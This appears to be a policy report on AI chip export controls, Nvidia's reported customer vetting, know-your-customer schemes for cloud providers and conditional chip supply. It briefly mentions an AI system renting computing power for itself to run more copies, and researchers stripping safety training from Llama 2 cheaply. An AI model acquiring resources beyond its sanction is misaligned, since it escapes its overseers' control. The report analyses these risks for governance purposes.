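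Nvidia neither confirmed nor denied the report. It told the news agency AFP that "America cannot win the AI race unless America's AI infrastructure wins worldwide", and argued that US policy encourages cloud providers to build on American technology. Its response reads more like an argument for selling chips widely than a defence of limiting sales.

Cloud providers complained, with one quoted in *Nvidia targets China's AI workarounds by imposing strict limits* (Udinmwen, 2026) as saying, "It will definitely hurt business." *Nvidia limits data center business with China to 49%* (Radar Digital, 2026) reported that Asian operators warned of commercial difficulties and that it was uncertain whether the 49% limit was mandatory.

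China's foreign ministry spokeswoman, Mao Ning, said she was not aware of the report, but that China hoped for a "fair, transparent and non-discriminatory business environment" for companies from every country. China's own policy favoured domestic suppliers, since a year earlier it had banned foreign AI chips from data centres that receive state funding.

### From half to nothing

The government's own rule on rentals took effect on 19 November. It requires a licence when the seller knows that a data centre will provide Chinese companies with "significant" computing power. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a guide by the law firm Morrison Foerster, gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's score on this measure is roughly its speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each number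 it handles. An H100 performs about 1,000 trillion 16-bit operations per second, for a score of about 16,000, so the threshold is about 750 H100s.

That limit is very low for frontier training. A run of 10^26 operations would take more than ten years on 750 H100s. A company can't get around the limit by spreading its work over several sites, because data centres that share work over a network count as one.

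Nvidia's limit is a share of the provider's business, while the government's is an absolute amount, so a provider can stay within either one and exceed the other. A week after the government's rule took effect, CNBC reported a third, much stricter condition. Companies that sell Nvidia chips had told neoclouds they would supply no GPUs if any of the capacity would go to Chinese renters (Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*). The table applies all three conditions to imaginary providers with H100s, in countries where ordinary sales need no licence.

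| Cloud provider | Nvidia's 51% rule | Government licence to supply it | Sellers' condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 chips, 600 rented to Chinese firms | Fails | Not needed | Fails |
| 10,000 chips, 4,000 rented to Chinese firms | Passes | Needed | Fails |
| 10,000 chips, 500 rented to Chinese firms | Passes | Not needed | Fails |

CNBC relied on two sources, and Nvidia did not immediately respond to CNBC. It isn't known whether Nvidia asked for the stricter condition or the sellers chose it themselves. The sellers may have found it easier to ban Chinese renters than to work out how close each neocloud was to the threshold. A neocloud that kept to Nvidia's limit could still be unable to find anyone willing to sell it Nvidia's chips.

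### The pressure from Washington

Smuggling cases gave Nvidia good reason to vet its customers more closely. Earlier in 2026, US prosecutors charged several senior employees of the server maker Super Micro with smuggling about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia AI servers into China, as Stan recounts. The alleged total is only about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in the autumn quarter, but that much hardware would give a single developer a lot of computing power. At the H100's original price, $2.5 billion would buy around 73,000 chips. Complete servers cost more per chip, so the true number is lower, but it could still be enough for a training run of 10^26 operations.

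The other case concerns Megaspeed, the data centre company on Nvidia's "no sell" list, which the Justice Department has been investigating. It became a scandal for Nvidia in the autumn of 2026. Inquisitr's *Commerce closes loophole letting Chinese firms rent US AI chips* (2026), citing The Hill, reports that Jensen Huang had acknowledged an affair with Alice Huang, a former Megaspeed executive. The Information alleged that the relationship had enabled more than $7 billion of chip sales to China. That is one outlet's allegation, and a fast-growing data centre company might have bought many chips anyway. China rejected allegations of spying that also surfaced, according to AFP's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang resigns*.

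Huang resigned on 12 November after two weeks of scandal, according to *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia CEO after 33 years, effective immediately* (Stanciuc, 2026). The report of the 51% rule therefore came out during the scandal. The two may be connected, but Nvidia's sales teams could also have been passing on the limit before the scandal began. The July review came before the scandal, so the scandal can't explain all of the vetting.

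Commerce was under pressure as well. On the day Huang resigned, The Information's *Commerce Department Finalizing Long-Awaited AI Remote Access Rule* reported that a planned rule on remote access to AI could help the department answer its critics. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) calls the rule the first policy response to the Huang scandal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) attributes the drafting to the Treasury and the National Security Council, so Commerce did not write the rule alone. Nvidia needed licences from a government in which several powerful offices wanted action on China.

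### Whose rules were they?

US law required some of this vetting, and Nvidia added the rest. Before 19 November, the law had no rule on what share of a cloud provider's business could be Chinese.

| Situation | What US law required | What Nvidia reportedly added |
|---|---|---|
| Selling to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary | A licence, since November 2023 | Nothing known |
| Selling to other Asian companies, mid-2026 | Asking questions when there were warning signs, and no sale known to be heading for China illegally | Site visits, interviews and a list of approved buyers |
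| Supplying clouds with Chinese clients, before 19 November | No limit on the Chinese share | At least 51% non-Chinese business in new contracts |
| Supplying clouds with Chinese clients, since 19 November | A licence above the threshold, and checks on who owns the customer | No change announced |

The law before 19 November is open to some argument. Morrison Foerster notes that the new rule contains contestable claims about the legal status of earlier data centre projects that served Chinese companies remotely. If the government is right, a cautious vendor had more legal reason to limit such business than the table suggests.

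The best argument that the vetting was state policy is that it went against Nvidia's commercial interests. Nvidia wants to sell to China and gains nothing obvious by turning away a cloud provider's Chinese clients, so it probably would not have vetted customers without pressure from Washington. The Commerce Department's part in the July review went beyond pressure, because an agency that oversees a company's checks and backs them politically is close to using the company as its inspector.

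American constitutional law makes a similar distinction. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), nursing home patients on a public health programme objected to being moved to cheaper care and argued that the state was responsible. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the homes had made the decisions themselves. A state is normally responsible for a private decision only if it used coercion or encouraged the decision so strongly that the choice was really its own. By that standard, the July review is easier to attribute to the government than the 51% rule is. No official is reported to have asked for 51%, and the threshold the government published two weeks later works quite differently.

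The goal was mostly the government's, but Nvidia seems to have chosen the 51% threshold, which matters a great deal to a provider with 60% Chinese business. Nvidia may have hoped that a moderate limit would make a government rule unnecessary, or it may have wanted to be able to describe its customers as mainly non-Chinese. Either way, it used discretion that the law had left open, and it changed what other companies could do. Those companies had little chance of avoiding the rule by switching suppliers, since export controls also apply to AMD's and Google's advanced chips. The 51% rule therefore meets the conditions for private governance, even if Nvidia adopted it to please a government.

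### How well can a vendor check?

Once it had reason to, Nvidia was able to investigate its customers quite thoroughly, examining buyers in three countries within a few months. A neocloud that wants scarce chips is unlikely to turn away Nvidia's staff, and few outside bodies could get that kind of access so quickly.

But Nvidia had already approved all the customers that failed in July. Either its earlier checks had missed the problems or it had not looked for them. Megaspeed had also been a customer before it was on the "no sell" list. And if the Super Micro charges are true, some of the people involved worked for one of the companies that build and sell Nvidia's servers, so a check on the final customer might not have covered them.

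SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). If those chips were about as efficient as the ones OpenAI used at the end of 2025, they would amount to roughly 1.3 million H100-equivalents. That is twice Epoch AI's middle estimate of the chips smuggled by the end of 2025, but within its range. The SemiAnalysis estimate doesn't show how many chips got through after Nvidia tightened its checks, so it is more useful for judging the old system than the new one.

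Rentals are harder to check than sales. An inspector can count the chips in a building, but the people using them may be in another country, and the client list can change the day after the visit. The November rule addresses this by covering later changes of use, even if whoever holds the chips by then took no part in the original sale. But the vendor's duty still depends on what it knew at the time of the transaction. After that, the vendor relies on the provider to report honestly or keep allowing inspections.

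Whoever vets customers also has to be independent of them. A chief executive's personal tie to someone at a customer company would be a conflict of interest even if it never affected an order. The directors' committee that Nvidia announced in late November could help if it can stop a sale that the chief executive wants.

Turning customers away also costs Nvidia little while chips are scarce, and nobody yet knows whether its reviews would be as strict if supply exceeded demand.

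### The cost to lawful businesses

Many of the companies these limits affect have broken no law. A Malaysian neocloud may have borrowed money and built a data centre to serve Chinese clients when the rules allowed it. Nvidia left existing contracts alone, which reduced the harm, but a neocloud that can't buy new chips on acceptable terms will fall behind within one or two chip generations.

The government's rule is stricter than Nvidia's for large projects, but it makes exceptions that do not appear in reports of Nvidia's rule. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products to online shoppers, because they don't pose the same security threat. A data centre that only ran such a system for a Chinese retailer could avoid the new licence requirement for rentals, but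 it would still count as Chinese business under Nvidia's limit, as reported. The sellers' condition would rule it out altogether.

The rule exempts American companies from the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries if the seller meets reporting requirements. An American hyperscaler in Malaysia can therefore buy chips without a licence, while a Malaysian competitor needs one even if it passed Nvidia's review.

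Within days, thousands of B300s, one of Nvidia's recent chips, came up for sale, many of them first intended for data centres serving Chinese firms. Asian data centres began seeking American clients, and B300 rental prices fell by about 7% in a month, as Stan reports. SemiAnalysis counts $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the government's rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI. That figure doesn't isolate the damage from Nvidia's own limit, because the rule came so soon afterwards, and some of the lost business is what the rule was meant to stop. Other developers benefited because more chips were available to rent, at lower prices.

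SemiAnalysis also expects Chinese laboratories to train their models in China and use data centres abroad to run them for users. If they do, the limits would affect which chips they train on more than how many customers they can serve. China has threatened countermeasures over the government's rule.

### A rule without a text

Nobody outside Nvidia can say exactly what the 51% rule requires. Stan first describes it as a share of services sold, Udinmwen as a share of revenue, and Stan's later article as a share of GPUs rented. A provider could pass one of these tests and fail another. Suppose it rents 6,000 older GPUs to non-Chinese clients at $2 an hour each and 4,000 newer ones to Chinese clients at $4. It passes by number of GPUs, since 60% go to non-Chinese clients, but fails by revenue, since those clients pay $12,000 of the $28,000 it earns each hour, or 43%.

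The reports also don't define a Chinese client. The government's rules are based on where a company or its ultimate parent has its headquarters. Nvidia may use the same test, but a provider with a client founded in Beijing and now based in Singapore would have to ask its sales representative, and a different representative might give a different answer. It is unclear how often Nvidia measures the share, or what happens to a provider that slips to 50% when a large American client leaves.

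The government's rule took effect on the day it was published, but BIS is accepting comments for 60 days and gave data centres that already served Chinese companies 90 days to get a licence if they wanted to continue. Companies can read the text, and their lawyers can argue about what it means. Customers that failed Nvidia's July review could reapply, but no report mentions any way to contest the 51% rule.

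Nvidia may have had reasons to avoid writing the rule down. China's competition regulator had already accused it of breaking a promise to supply the Chinese market on non-discriminatory terms, and a document limiting Chinese business worldwide would be useful evidence. An oral rule is also easier to change or drop as Washington's demands shift. In February Nvidia had not accepted a written KYC duty, but in the following months it reportedly ran checks that were in some ways more intrusive. These positions are not necessarily inconsistent, because the chips and customers were different. But Nvidia can relax its own checks whenever it likes, which it could not have done with a written duty that the government could enforce.

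## How would know-your-customer checks work as a safety measure?

A government could use know-your-customer (KYC) checks to find out who is using enough computing power to train a frontier model, but it would learn little about how that developer builds or tests the model. In its 2026 reviews, Nvidia looked for links to China. Since at least 2023, researchers have also proposed that cloud providers carry out checks for safety reasons, under government rules.

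### Where the checks come from

Know-your-customer checks come from banking. To catch money laundering and the financing of terrorism, American law requires banks to verify who their customers are and who ultimately owns them, look more closely at risky customers, and report suspicious activity to the Treasury. A bank can follow these rules without learning whether a customer's factory is safe to work in.

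*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed similar rules for companies that rent out AI chips, and drew some warnings from the banks' experience. From 1972 to 1985 regulators did not enforce the reporting rules, and few banks complied. Reporting rose sharply only after regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000. Banks had to report transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so customers then began breaking larger sums into smaller ones. Congress later made this practice, called structuring, a crime.

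### The 2023 proposal, step by step

Providers would need to check only the largest users, those whose computing use exceeds a threshold. Egan and Heim would measure this use in total operations and initially set the threshold at about the amount used to train GPT-4 or Claude 2, which were then among the leading models. Cloud providers bill by the chip-hour, so they can work out a customer's total without looking at its code or data.

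A provider can't be certain which customers will cross the threshold, but it would normally know about a large order in advance, because customers who want thousands of chips usually have to reserve them and negotiate with a sales team. For other customers, Egan and Heim suggest warnings at, say, 50% and 80% of the threshold. A customer that reached the threshold without completing its checks would lose access.

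The provider would then establish who the customer is. It would collect proof of incorporation, the names of directors and senior managers, and the identity of every beneficial owner, meaning anyone who owns at least 25% of the company or exercises substantial control over it. It would verify these details against government registers. If five shareholders each own 20%, none meets the ownership test, and the provider would have to find out who exercises substantial control. It would also ask in general terms what the computing power is for and whether the customer plans to sublet any.

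After that, the provider would watch for changes, such as when a customer that said it would serve users seems to be training a model instead. It would report customers that match a high-risk profile set by the government. Some warning signs are familiar from export controls, like strong ties to a country of concern. Others are an unclear source of funding and a request for far more computing power than today's leading models need. A request of that size could give the government early notice of a jump in AI capabilities, even if the customer was respectable.

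The government could also order a provider to pause or stop service to a customer that broke the rules. Providers would keep records of whom they served and whom they refused. Egan and Heim want the records for investigations and to show compliance, but they could also help a customer that thought a refusal was unfair. Customers in Nvidia's queue have no such record.

### What a cloud provider can and can't see

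Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, gave providers a larger part in regulation, with four roles:

- A securer protects data centres and the models inside them from theft and attack.
- A record keeper stores basic information about who used how much computing power.
- A verifier checks customers' identities and some facts about what they are doing.
- An enforcer limits or ends access for customers that break the rules.

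Airlines already do much of this for governments by keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing to board some people. An AI provider acting as an enforcer might turn away a developer that lacked a legally required licence, or shut down an AI system that was spreading like a computer worm.

The verifier's job is the hardest. Heim and colleagues think a provider could probably tell from bills and basic technical data whether a customer is training a large model or running one, and how much computing power the work has used. Without direct access to the customer's code and data, it couldn't tell what data went into the model or whether the developer had run a particular safety test. They hope "confidential computing", which hides a customer's work even from the company that owns the machine, will eventually help. With more research, it might let the customer prove a single fact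 about that work without revealing the rest.

Some of the largest developers own their chips and have no outside provider to check them. Both papers propose covering computing power that a company supplies to itself, so that a developer can't escape the rules by building its own data centre. But an identity check makes little sense when the customer and provider are the same company. For a company like xAI, the duty would mean reporting its own use, and someone else would have to verify the report.

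### The American attempt to require checks

The United States came close to requiring cloud providers to run know-your-customer checks, though only on foreign customers. In January 2021 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud providers verify who was opening accounts, because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, extended the idea to AI. Providers would have to tell the government when a foreign customer trained a model that could help with serious cyberattacks. Until Commerce wrote its own definition, that meant a model trained with more than 10^26 operations on a large cluster of connected chips.

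On 29 January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have applied to American cloud providers and their foreign resellers, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Government Proposes New Requirements for U.S. IaaS Providers* (IaaS, or infrastructure as a service, is the rental of computing hardware over the internet). Each provider would have needed a written Customer Identification Program, which the National Law Review likened to banks' know-your-customer records. The provider would have had to form a reasonable belief about the identity of foreign account holders and their beneficial owners, and keep the evidence for two years after the account closed or became inactive.

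This rule would not have required checks on American customers. Heim and colleagues recommended adding them because an American company could just as easily build a dangerous model.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, before Commerce had finished the rule. The identity checks could have continued, because they rest on Trump's own 2021 order, but the proposal appears to have stalled. In June 2026, two members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and John Moolenaar, introduced a bill that would let cloud providers report suspected misuse voluntarily, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (2026). Such a bill would be less necessary if the reports proposed in 2024 were already mandatory. Some export deals still include similar KYC duties, which the administration has imposed country by country or case by case, according to Morgan Lewis' *Key US Export Controls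 Considerations for Global Data Center Projects* (2026).

Congress has also considered giving BIS power over chip rentals. The House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, eeNews Europe reported. The act would extend export controls to remote uses of American technology that officials determine "could pose a serious risk" to national security or foreign policy, according to Baker McKenzie's *US House Passes Remote Access Security Act*. The bill then went to the Senate's banking committee, the law firm Latham & Watkins reported. It was still moving through Congress on 30 July, according to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026).

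Supporters of the bill thought BIS lacked the authority to act alone. Senator McCormick's office (2025) argued that the bureau couldn't require a licence from someone who trained a model on rented chips. BIS had said in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power over the cloud was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The November 2026 rule works around that position by requiring a licence to supply the chips rather than to rent them out. The bill would give BIS clearer power over rentals, although the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's brief *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)* argues that the Senate version defines cloud services too narrowly.

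The November rule contains a KYC duty. The Bureau of Industry and Security requires exporters and data centres to perform "robust due diligence" on their customers, including checks for direct and indirect ownership by people in arms-embargoed countries or Macau. But the duty serves a narrow purpose, so a French company with French owners could easily pass the checks and train a dangerous model in a Norwegian data centre.

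### Checking a sale and checking a rental

A chip vendor has one good chance to check a customer, before shipping the chips, whereas a cloud provider can keep checking for as long as the contract lasts.

| | Vendor selling chips | Cloud provider renting them out |
|---|---|---|
| When it can check | Before delivery | Before access begins, and throughout the contract |
| What it can see | The buyer, its owners, the number of chips and the delivery address | The customer, its owners, its chip-hours and general patterns of use |
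| What it can miss | Resale, subletting or a change of purpose | The data, the details of the work and the customer's accounts elsewhere |
| What it can do later | Refuse to sell more | Reduce or end access |

Egan and Heim prefer to regulate cloud rentals largely because access is reversible. A country that lets a company buy chips can't easily take them back, and small purchases can add up to a large cluster. A cloud provider can let a customer use a modest amount of computing power and end that access if the customer asks for more. Cloud rules can also be less restrictive for harmless customers, since the government doesn't have to choose between blocking every chip sale and losing control of the chips.

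Cutting off a customer's access has limits. If a provider does so two months into a three-month training run, the customer may already have saved a copy of the partly trained model elsewhere and could resume training once it found other chips. If the model is finished, the provider can stop serving it from its own data centres but can't recall copies.

The vendor's one advantage is its reach. Nvidia's chips are in data centres across the world, including many whose owners have no cloud business, so a check at the point of sale can cover companies that don't appear in any cloud provider's records. Sales through resellers weaken this advantage.

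### Better checks, and someone to check the checkers

Avellar and Grunewald set out how the US could improve checks on chip sales within about a year. They say that exporters mostly collect documents at present, and sometimes compare them with local business registers. In high-risk cases, for example when an order doesn't fit the buyer's business, exporters would do more:

1. The exporter collects the buyer's full ownership structure, the names of its executives and main shareholders, the planned use of the chips and the address where they will run.
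2. It screens those names against government blacklists, usually with software that searches corporate records for hidden links.
3. It certifies to BIS that it has verified the owners and resolved any warning signs, and uploads the evidence.

A second proposal would check the exporters. An accredited auditor or screening service would prepare a KYC report on each customer buying more than a set number of chips. BIS software would compare the reports with export licences and shipping records to flag large shipments with no report. BIS officers would then review the high-risk cases. This could work with a small government staff, but the accreditation system doesn't exist yet.

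Avellar and Grunewald rate both measures "medium" for effectiveness, meaning that the measures give meaningful assurance but a sophisticated actor could evade them. The ratings are the researchers' own judgement and aren't based on tests. Screening software may miss a well-hidden owner who doesn't appear in its data. The researchers also warn that a KYC check works before export and can't monitor what happens afterwards, so a buyer that was honest when checked could still resell its chips later.

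They give three methods the top rating: on-site inspections, surprise requests to send back a particular chip, and software that estimates a chip's location from how quickly it responds to a signal. All three help to establish where chips are rather than who is using them. Even inspections can fail. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors allege that the smugglers filled a site with dummy servers carrying copied serial-number labels, and that one of them posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the inspection.

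For cloud providers, Avellar and Grunewald propose audits of how much computing power each customer has received. The provider would calculate each customer's total operations, compare the result with its bills and report the totals twice a year. These audits also get a "medium" rating.

### An order for 30,000 chips

Suppose a firm founded eight months ago wants 30,000 H100s. It has five shareholders with 20% each and says it will train a model for drug design. At 40% of their peak speed, the chips would perform about 10^24 operations a day. If the KYC threshold were 10^26 operations, the firm could reach it in about 97 days.

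If the firm buys the chips, which would have cost roughly $1 billion at their original price, the vendor can ask how such a young company got the money. It can investigate the five shareholders and check that the delivery address is a real data centre with enough power. If the order includes fast networking equipment, the firm probably means to train a large model. But the vendor can't tell how long the training run will last, and the firm would cross the threshold between day 90 and day 100. Once the chips have arrived, the vendor may never find out whether the firm crossed it.

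If the firm rents them instead, the cloud provider can ask the same questions and track the firm's total computing use. It would get its 50% warning on about day 48 and its 80% warning on about day 77. It could probably confirm that the firm was training something large, but not that the model was for drug design. It also wouldn't know how much of the total went into any one model. Egan and Heim note that developing a model can take two to four times the computing power of the final training run because of the trial versions, so when the firm's total reached 10^26, its largest model might have used only a quarter to a half of that.

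An auditor could check whether the firm's supplier had done its job. For a sale, the auditor would check that the vendor had investigated all five shareholders and that the shipping records matched the order. The auditor could also visit and count the chips, though the count would only show how many were there that day. For a rental, the auditor could recalculate the firm's total from the provider's logs and bills. But with reports due twice a year, the firm might finish its 97-day run months before anyone outside the provider saw the figures. Audits are mainly useful for discouraging false records, and much less useful for stopping a training run in progress.

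### Objections and replies

Cloud customers expect confidentiality, and a developer's training plans are among its most valuable secrets. Egan and Heim reply that their scheme needs only identity documents and the kind of information providers already use for billing. This partly addresses the concern, since the provider already knows how many chips a customer rents and would report only high-risk customers to the government. But limiting the checks also limits what the provider learns. A customer could falsely describe its work as drug design, because the provider wouldn't read its code.

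Others worry about the cost of compliance. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022, but they expect the cost for AI to be much lower because a high threshold would exempt nearly everyone. Training GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million, and a firm with that budget can afford the paperwork.

A delay could cost the firm in the example more than the paperwork. At $3 per chip-hour, it would pay about $15 million a week for its 30,000 chips. If the chips sat idle during a four-week check and the firm still had to pay for them, it would lose about $60 million. An established developer would clear the check faster because the provider already knows it. A government could limit these losses by setting a deadline for the provider's decision and letting the firm complete the check before its rental begins.

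Any fixed threshold also goes out of date. If the computing power needed for a given capability falls sixfold a year, the central estimate given earlier, then a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today will take about 2.8 × 10^24 in two years. Some 900 H100s could do that in 90 days, at a rental cost of less than $6 million. Egan and Heim propose regular reviews of the threshold for this reason. But a lower threshold would cover many more small firms, which weakens their answer on cost. The government would have to decide whether to track every model above a certain level of danger or only the most advanced ones. If it tracks only the most advanced, it may be able to keep the threshold where it is or even raise it.

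A computing threshold for customers should stay useful longer than one for individual models. Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations each, so a per-model threshold at that level would have missed them. A rule that counted all the computing a customer used, including for experiments and services, would easily have covered Anthropic.

Customers could also evade the threshold by splitting their work among providers, as people once split bank deposits. If the firm in the example rented 10,000 chips from each of three providers, each provider would see about a third of the threshold after 97 days, and none would get even the 50% warning. A single training run is difficult to split this way, but experiments and the work of serving users are much easier to split.

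Egan and Heim propose that providers share information, and that the government publish guidance on what is allowed, because competition law makes companies nervous about sharing. They point out that American competition authorities have already accepted the sharing of information about cybersecurity threats. Providers could also use a method called private set intersection, which lets two companies find the names on both their customer lists without revealing the others. This would catch a firm that used its own name with each provider, but not one that used three shell companies, unless the providers had traced them to the same owner.

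Finally, some providers, such as Google, Amazon and Microsoft, compete with the customers they would inspect. A provider could learn about a rival's plans from the rival's KYC file, or delay the check. Heim and colleagues expect the effect on competition to be limited because the rules would cover only the largest providers and customers running very expensive workloads, but those customers are the most likely to be rivals.

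The conflict can also make a provider too lenient. A cloud company that expects to earn hundreds of millions of dollars from a customer has good reason not to ask awkward questions, as the banks did before 1985. An independent auditor would help with both problems if it ran the check and told the provider only whether the customer passed. The provider would still know how many chips its rival was using, because it bills the rival for them.

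### Knowing who and knowing how

A know-your-customer (KYC) check would give the same result for two developers with reputable owners, clean finances and identical chip orders, even if their safety practices differed. One might spend months testing whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, and delay the release when it found a problem, while the other skipped the tests.

Egan and Heim suggest that if the government made safe-development practices compulsory, a provider could ask customers to confirm that they followed them before granting access. This is only a partial remedy, because the provider would be relying on the customer's word. To check the claim, someone would have to examine the model and the developer's test results, and a cloud company's sales or compliance staff are unlikely to be the right people for that.

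Identity checks are more useful for safety when another rule covers the model itself. Biden's order also required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety test results with the government. A regulator with both customer records and test results could look for developers that had used enormous amounts of computing power but reported no tests. Heim and colleagues list this kind of monitoring among the uses of providers' records. Trump's revocation of the order ended its test reporting requirement, so regulators can no longer use the order to make this comparison.

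An identity check could directly address one risk. Egan and Heim mention that an AI system might try to rent computing power for itself, for example to run more copies. A provider could make this harder by requiring a real legal entity with identifiable people behind it, though the system might still find a person willing to open an account.

Checks on large users would miss dangers that need little computing power. Egan and Heim acknowledge that some fairly simple models already raise concerns about biological and chemical weapons. Avellar and Grunewald similarly argue that the most worrying uses of chips may not require very many.

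KYC checks would also reveal little about the developers that matter most today, since who runs OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind is public knowledge. The checks would reveal the most about a well-funded newcomer that no regulator had heard of.

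## Could chips be withheld from developers that fail safety conditions?

A chip vendor could refuse to supply developers that fail safety conditions, and during a shortage this would cost it very little. But other developers would get the refused chips, and the vendor would have only weak control over chips it had already delivered. Under this scheme, called conditional supply, a developer might have to let an independent auditor test its models for dangerous abilities, or show that it could protect the models from theft. A know-your-customer check doesn't cover either requirement, so somebody would have to set the conditions and judge who had met them.

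### Why start with chips

Sastry and colleagues argue that compute is the easiest ingredient of AI to control. Data and algorithms are information, and anyone who has a copy can make more. In the 1970s the US government tried to restrict access to RSA, an encryption algorithm, and failed. Chips are different in four ways:

- Large groups of them are detectable, because they fill big buildings that use a lot of electricity.
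- They are excludable, meaning that whoever holds a chip can stop other people from using it.
- They are quantifiable. An inspector can count them and look up how fast they are.
- They come from a concentrated supply chain. TSMC makes most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build.

AI chips are also rare. In 2022 they made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced, so a rule could cover them without affecting ordinary computers.

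These properties help a government more than they help a vendor. The vendor can deny people access to a chip only until it delivers the chip, after which the buyer decides who can use it.

Allocation is the paper's term for the power to influence "which AI systems are built, when, and by whom". Policymakers could use it to give more compute to socially useful work, such as public health or defences against cyberattacks. They could shift compute towards poorer countries, universities and start-ups. They could also slow down or speed up the whole field, or pool chips in a joint international project modelled on the physics laboratory CERN.

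Sastry and colleagues call allocation a blunt tool because whoever uses it has to know in advance which developers will do harm. Officials could abuse it, or powerful companies could use it against competitors. It would also miss some dangers that require little compute. Researchers removed the safety training from Meta's publicly released Llama 2 Chat model with a single GPU and $200. Sastry and colleagues therefore recommend controls on compute only for harms so large that nobody could pay for them afterwards.

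### Who would decide

Hardly anyone seems to have proposed that a vendor set safety conditions on its own. The closest Sastry and colleagues' paper comes is a footnote, which mentions that chip producers could use remote controls to enforce their own terms of service but doesn't recommend that they do.

The paper takes nearly the opposite view of cloud providers. A provider could require a developer to submit audit results before a large deployment, and cut off its computing power if it later broke the rules. Sastry and colleagues would have regulators make these decisions and providers carry them out, because a company that earns money from access will tend to grant too much of it. The same division could apply to a chip vendor, which would ship only to developers with a valid certificate.

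A government could also act as an intermediary between the vendor and its customers. In the paper's "compute reserve", one or more governments would buy most or all of the leading chips at market prices, then resell or rent them at a pace they considered safe. The US government could already use the Defense Production Act to buy the chips, since the act allows it to place orders that suppliers must fill first.

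Two papers from 2025 would leave the decision to states acting together. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. The treaty is meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than humans until researchers know how to make it safe. It would ban training runs of more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 that can produce a frontier model today, and require approval and monitoring for runs between 10^22 and 10^24.

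Controlling chip sales is central to enforcing the treaty. A technical body set up by the coalition would have to authorise and track every sale of AI chips. By default, it would approve sales within the coalition and refuse sales to anyone outside it. Members would have to put any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s in a declared facility, and give two weeks' notice before moving chips. The treaty's executive council could also cap the world's annual production. So the main condition for buying chips would be that the buyer's country had joined, but even the most careful developer in a member country couldn't use them to train a frontier model.

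*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) describes a more elaborate "pause button". An international body would sort buyers into classes and limit how many chips each could have. Governments would set production quotas for chipmakers, as the United States already does for makers of controlled drugs. The paper draws some lessons from voluntary schemes but concludes that "voluntary measures will not suffice", because the rewards for breaking a promise would be too great. The same reasoning counts against relying on a vendor's goodwill.

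Neither treaty is close to adoption. Scher and colleagues say the political will for theirs doesn't exist, and suggest working up to it in stages.

### Three orders and 100,000 chips

Suppose a vendor has 100,000 chips to sell this quarter, and three developers, A, B and C, order a total of 150,000. If the vendor fills their orders proportionally, each gets two-thirds of what it ordered. Now suppose C fails a safety condition and the vendor refuses to supply it.

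| Developer | Order | Chips if the vendor supplies all three | Chips if it refuses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60,000 | 40,000 | about 54,500 |
| B | 50,000 | 33,333 | about 45,500 |
| C | 40,000 | 26,667 | 0 |
| Total | 150,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 |

The vendor sells 100,000 chips either way, so refusing C costs it nothing this quarter. It may lose C as a future customer, but it has plenty of others.

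The refusal also doesn't reduce total compute, because A and B each get about 36% more chips than they would have had. If these were their only chips, the extra compute would be equal to about five weeks of frontier progress, by the estimate from Ho and colleagues used earlier. This is a good result if C was reckless and the others are careful, but a bad one if the danger comes from the most capable models, whoever builds them, because the refusal helps the two largest developers build theirs.

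To slow everyone down, the vendor would have to leave C's 26,667 chips unsold, losing around $900 million in revenue at the H100's original price of about $34,000. A compute reserve could get a similar result without that loss. In one of Sastry and colleagues' illustrations, the reserve lets suppliers fill only half of each order and buys the leftover chips. Here A, B and C would receive 30,000, 25,000 and 20,000 chips, and the reserve would buy the remaining 25,000 for about $850 million of public money.

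Refusing C becomes expensive once the vendor can make more chips than A and B want.

| Chips available | Sold if the vendor supplies all three | Sold if it refuses C | Lost sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 120,000 | 120,000 | 110,000 | 10,000 |
| 160,000 | 150,000 | 110,000 | 40,000 |

In the last case, a real glut, the vendor loses about $1.4 billion in sales. The threat to withhold chips also works less well, because C can probably buy or rent them elsewhere. In a shortage, C would accept quite demanding conditions to get its 26,667 chips. Ideally, C would then fix the problem and the vendor would never have to carry out the threat. The threat is therefore strongest in a shortage, when it also costs the vendor least, and a safety scheme that relied on the shortage would stop working when the shortage ended.

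### What a vendor can enforce after the sale

A developer may meet every condition when it buys its chips and stop its safety tests a month later. A developer that is refused chips could also rent them from another developer, much as Anthropic rented xAI's data centre. To prevent either, the vendor would need some influence over chips it has already sold.

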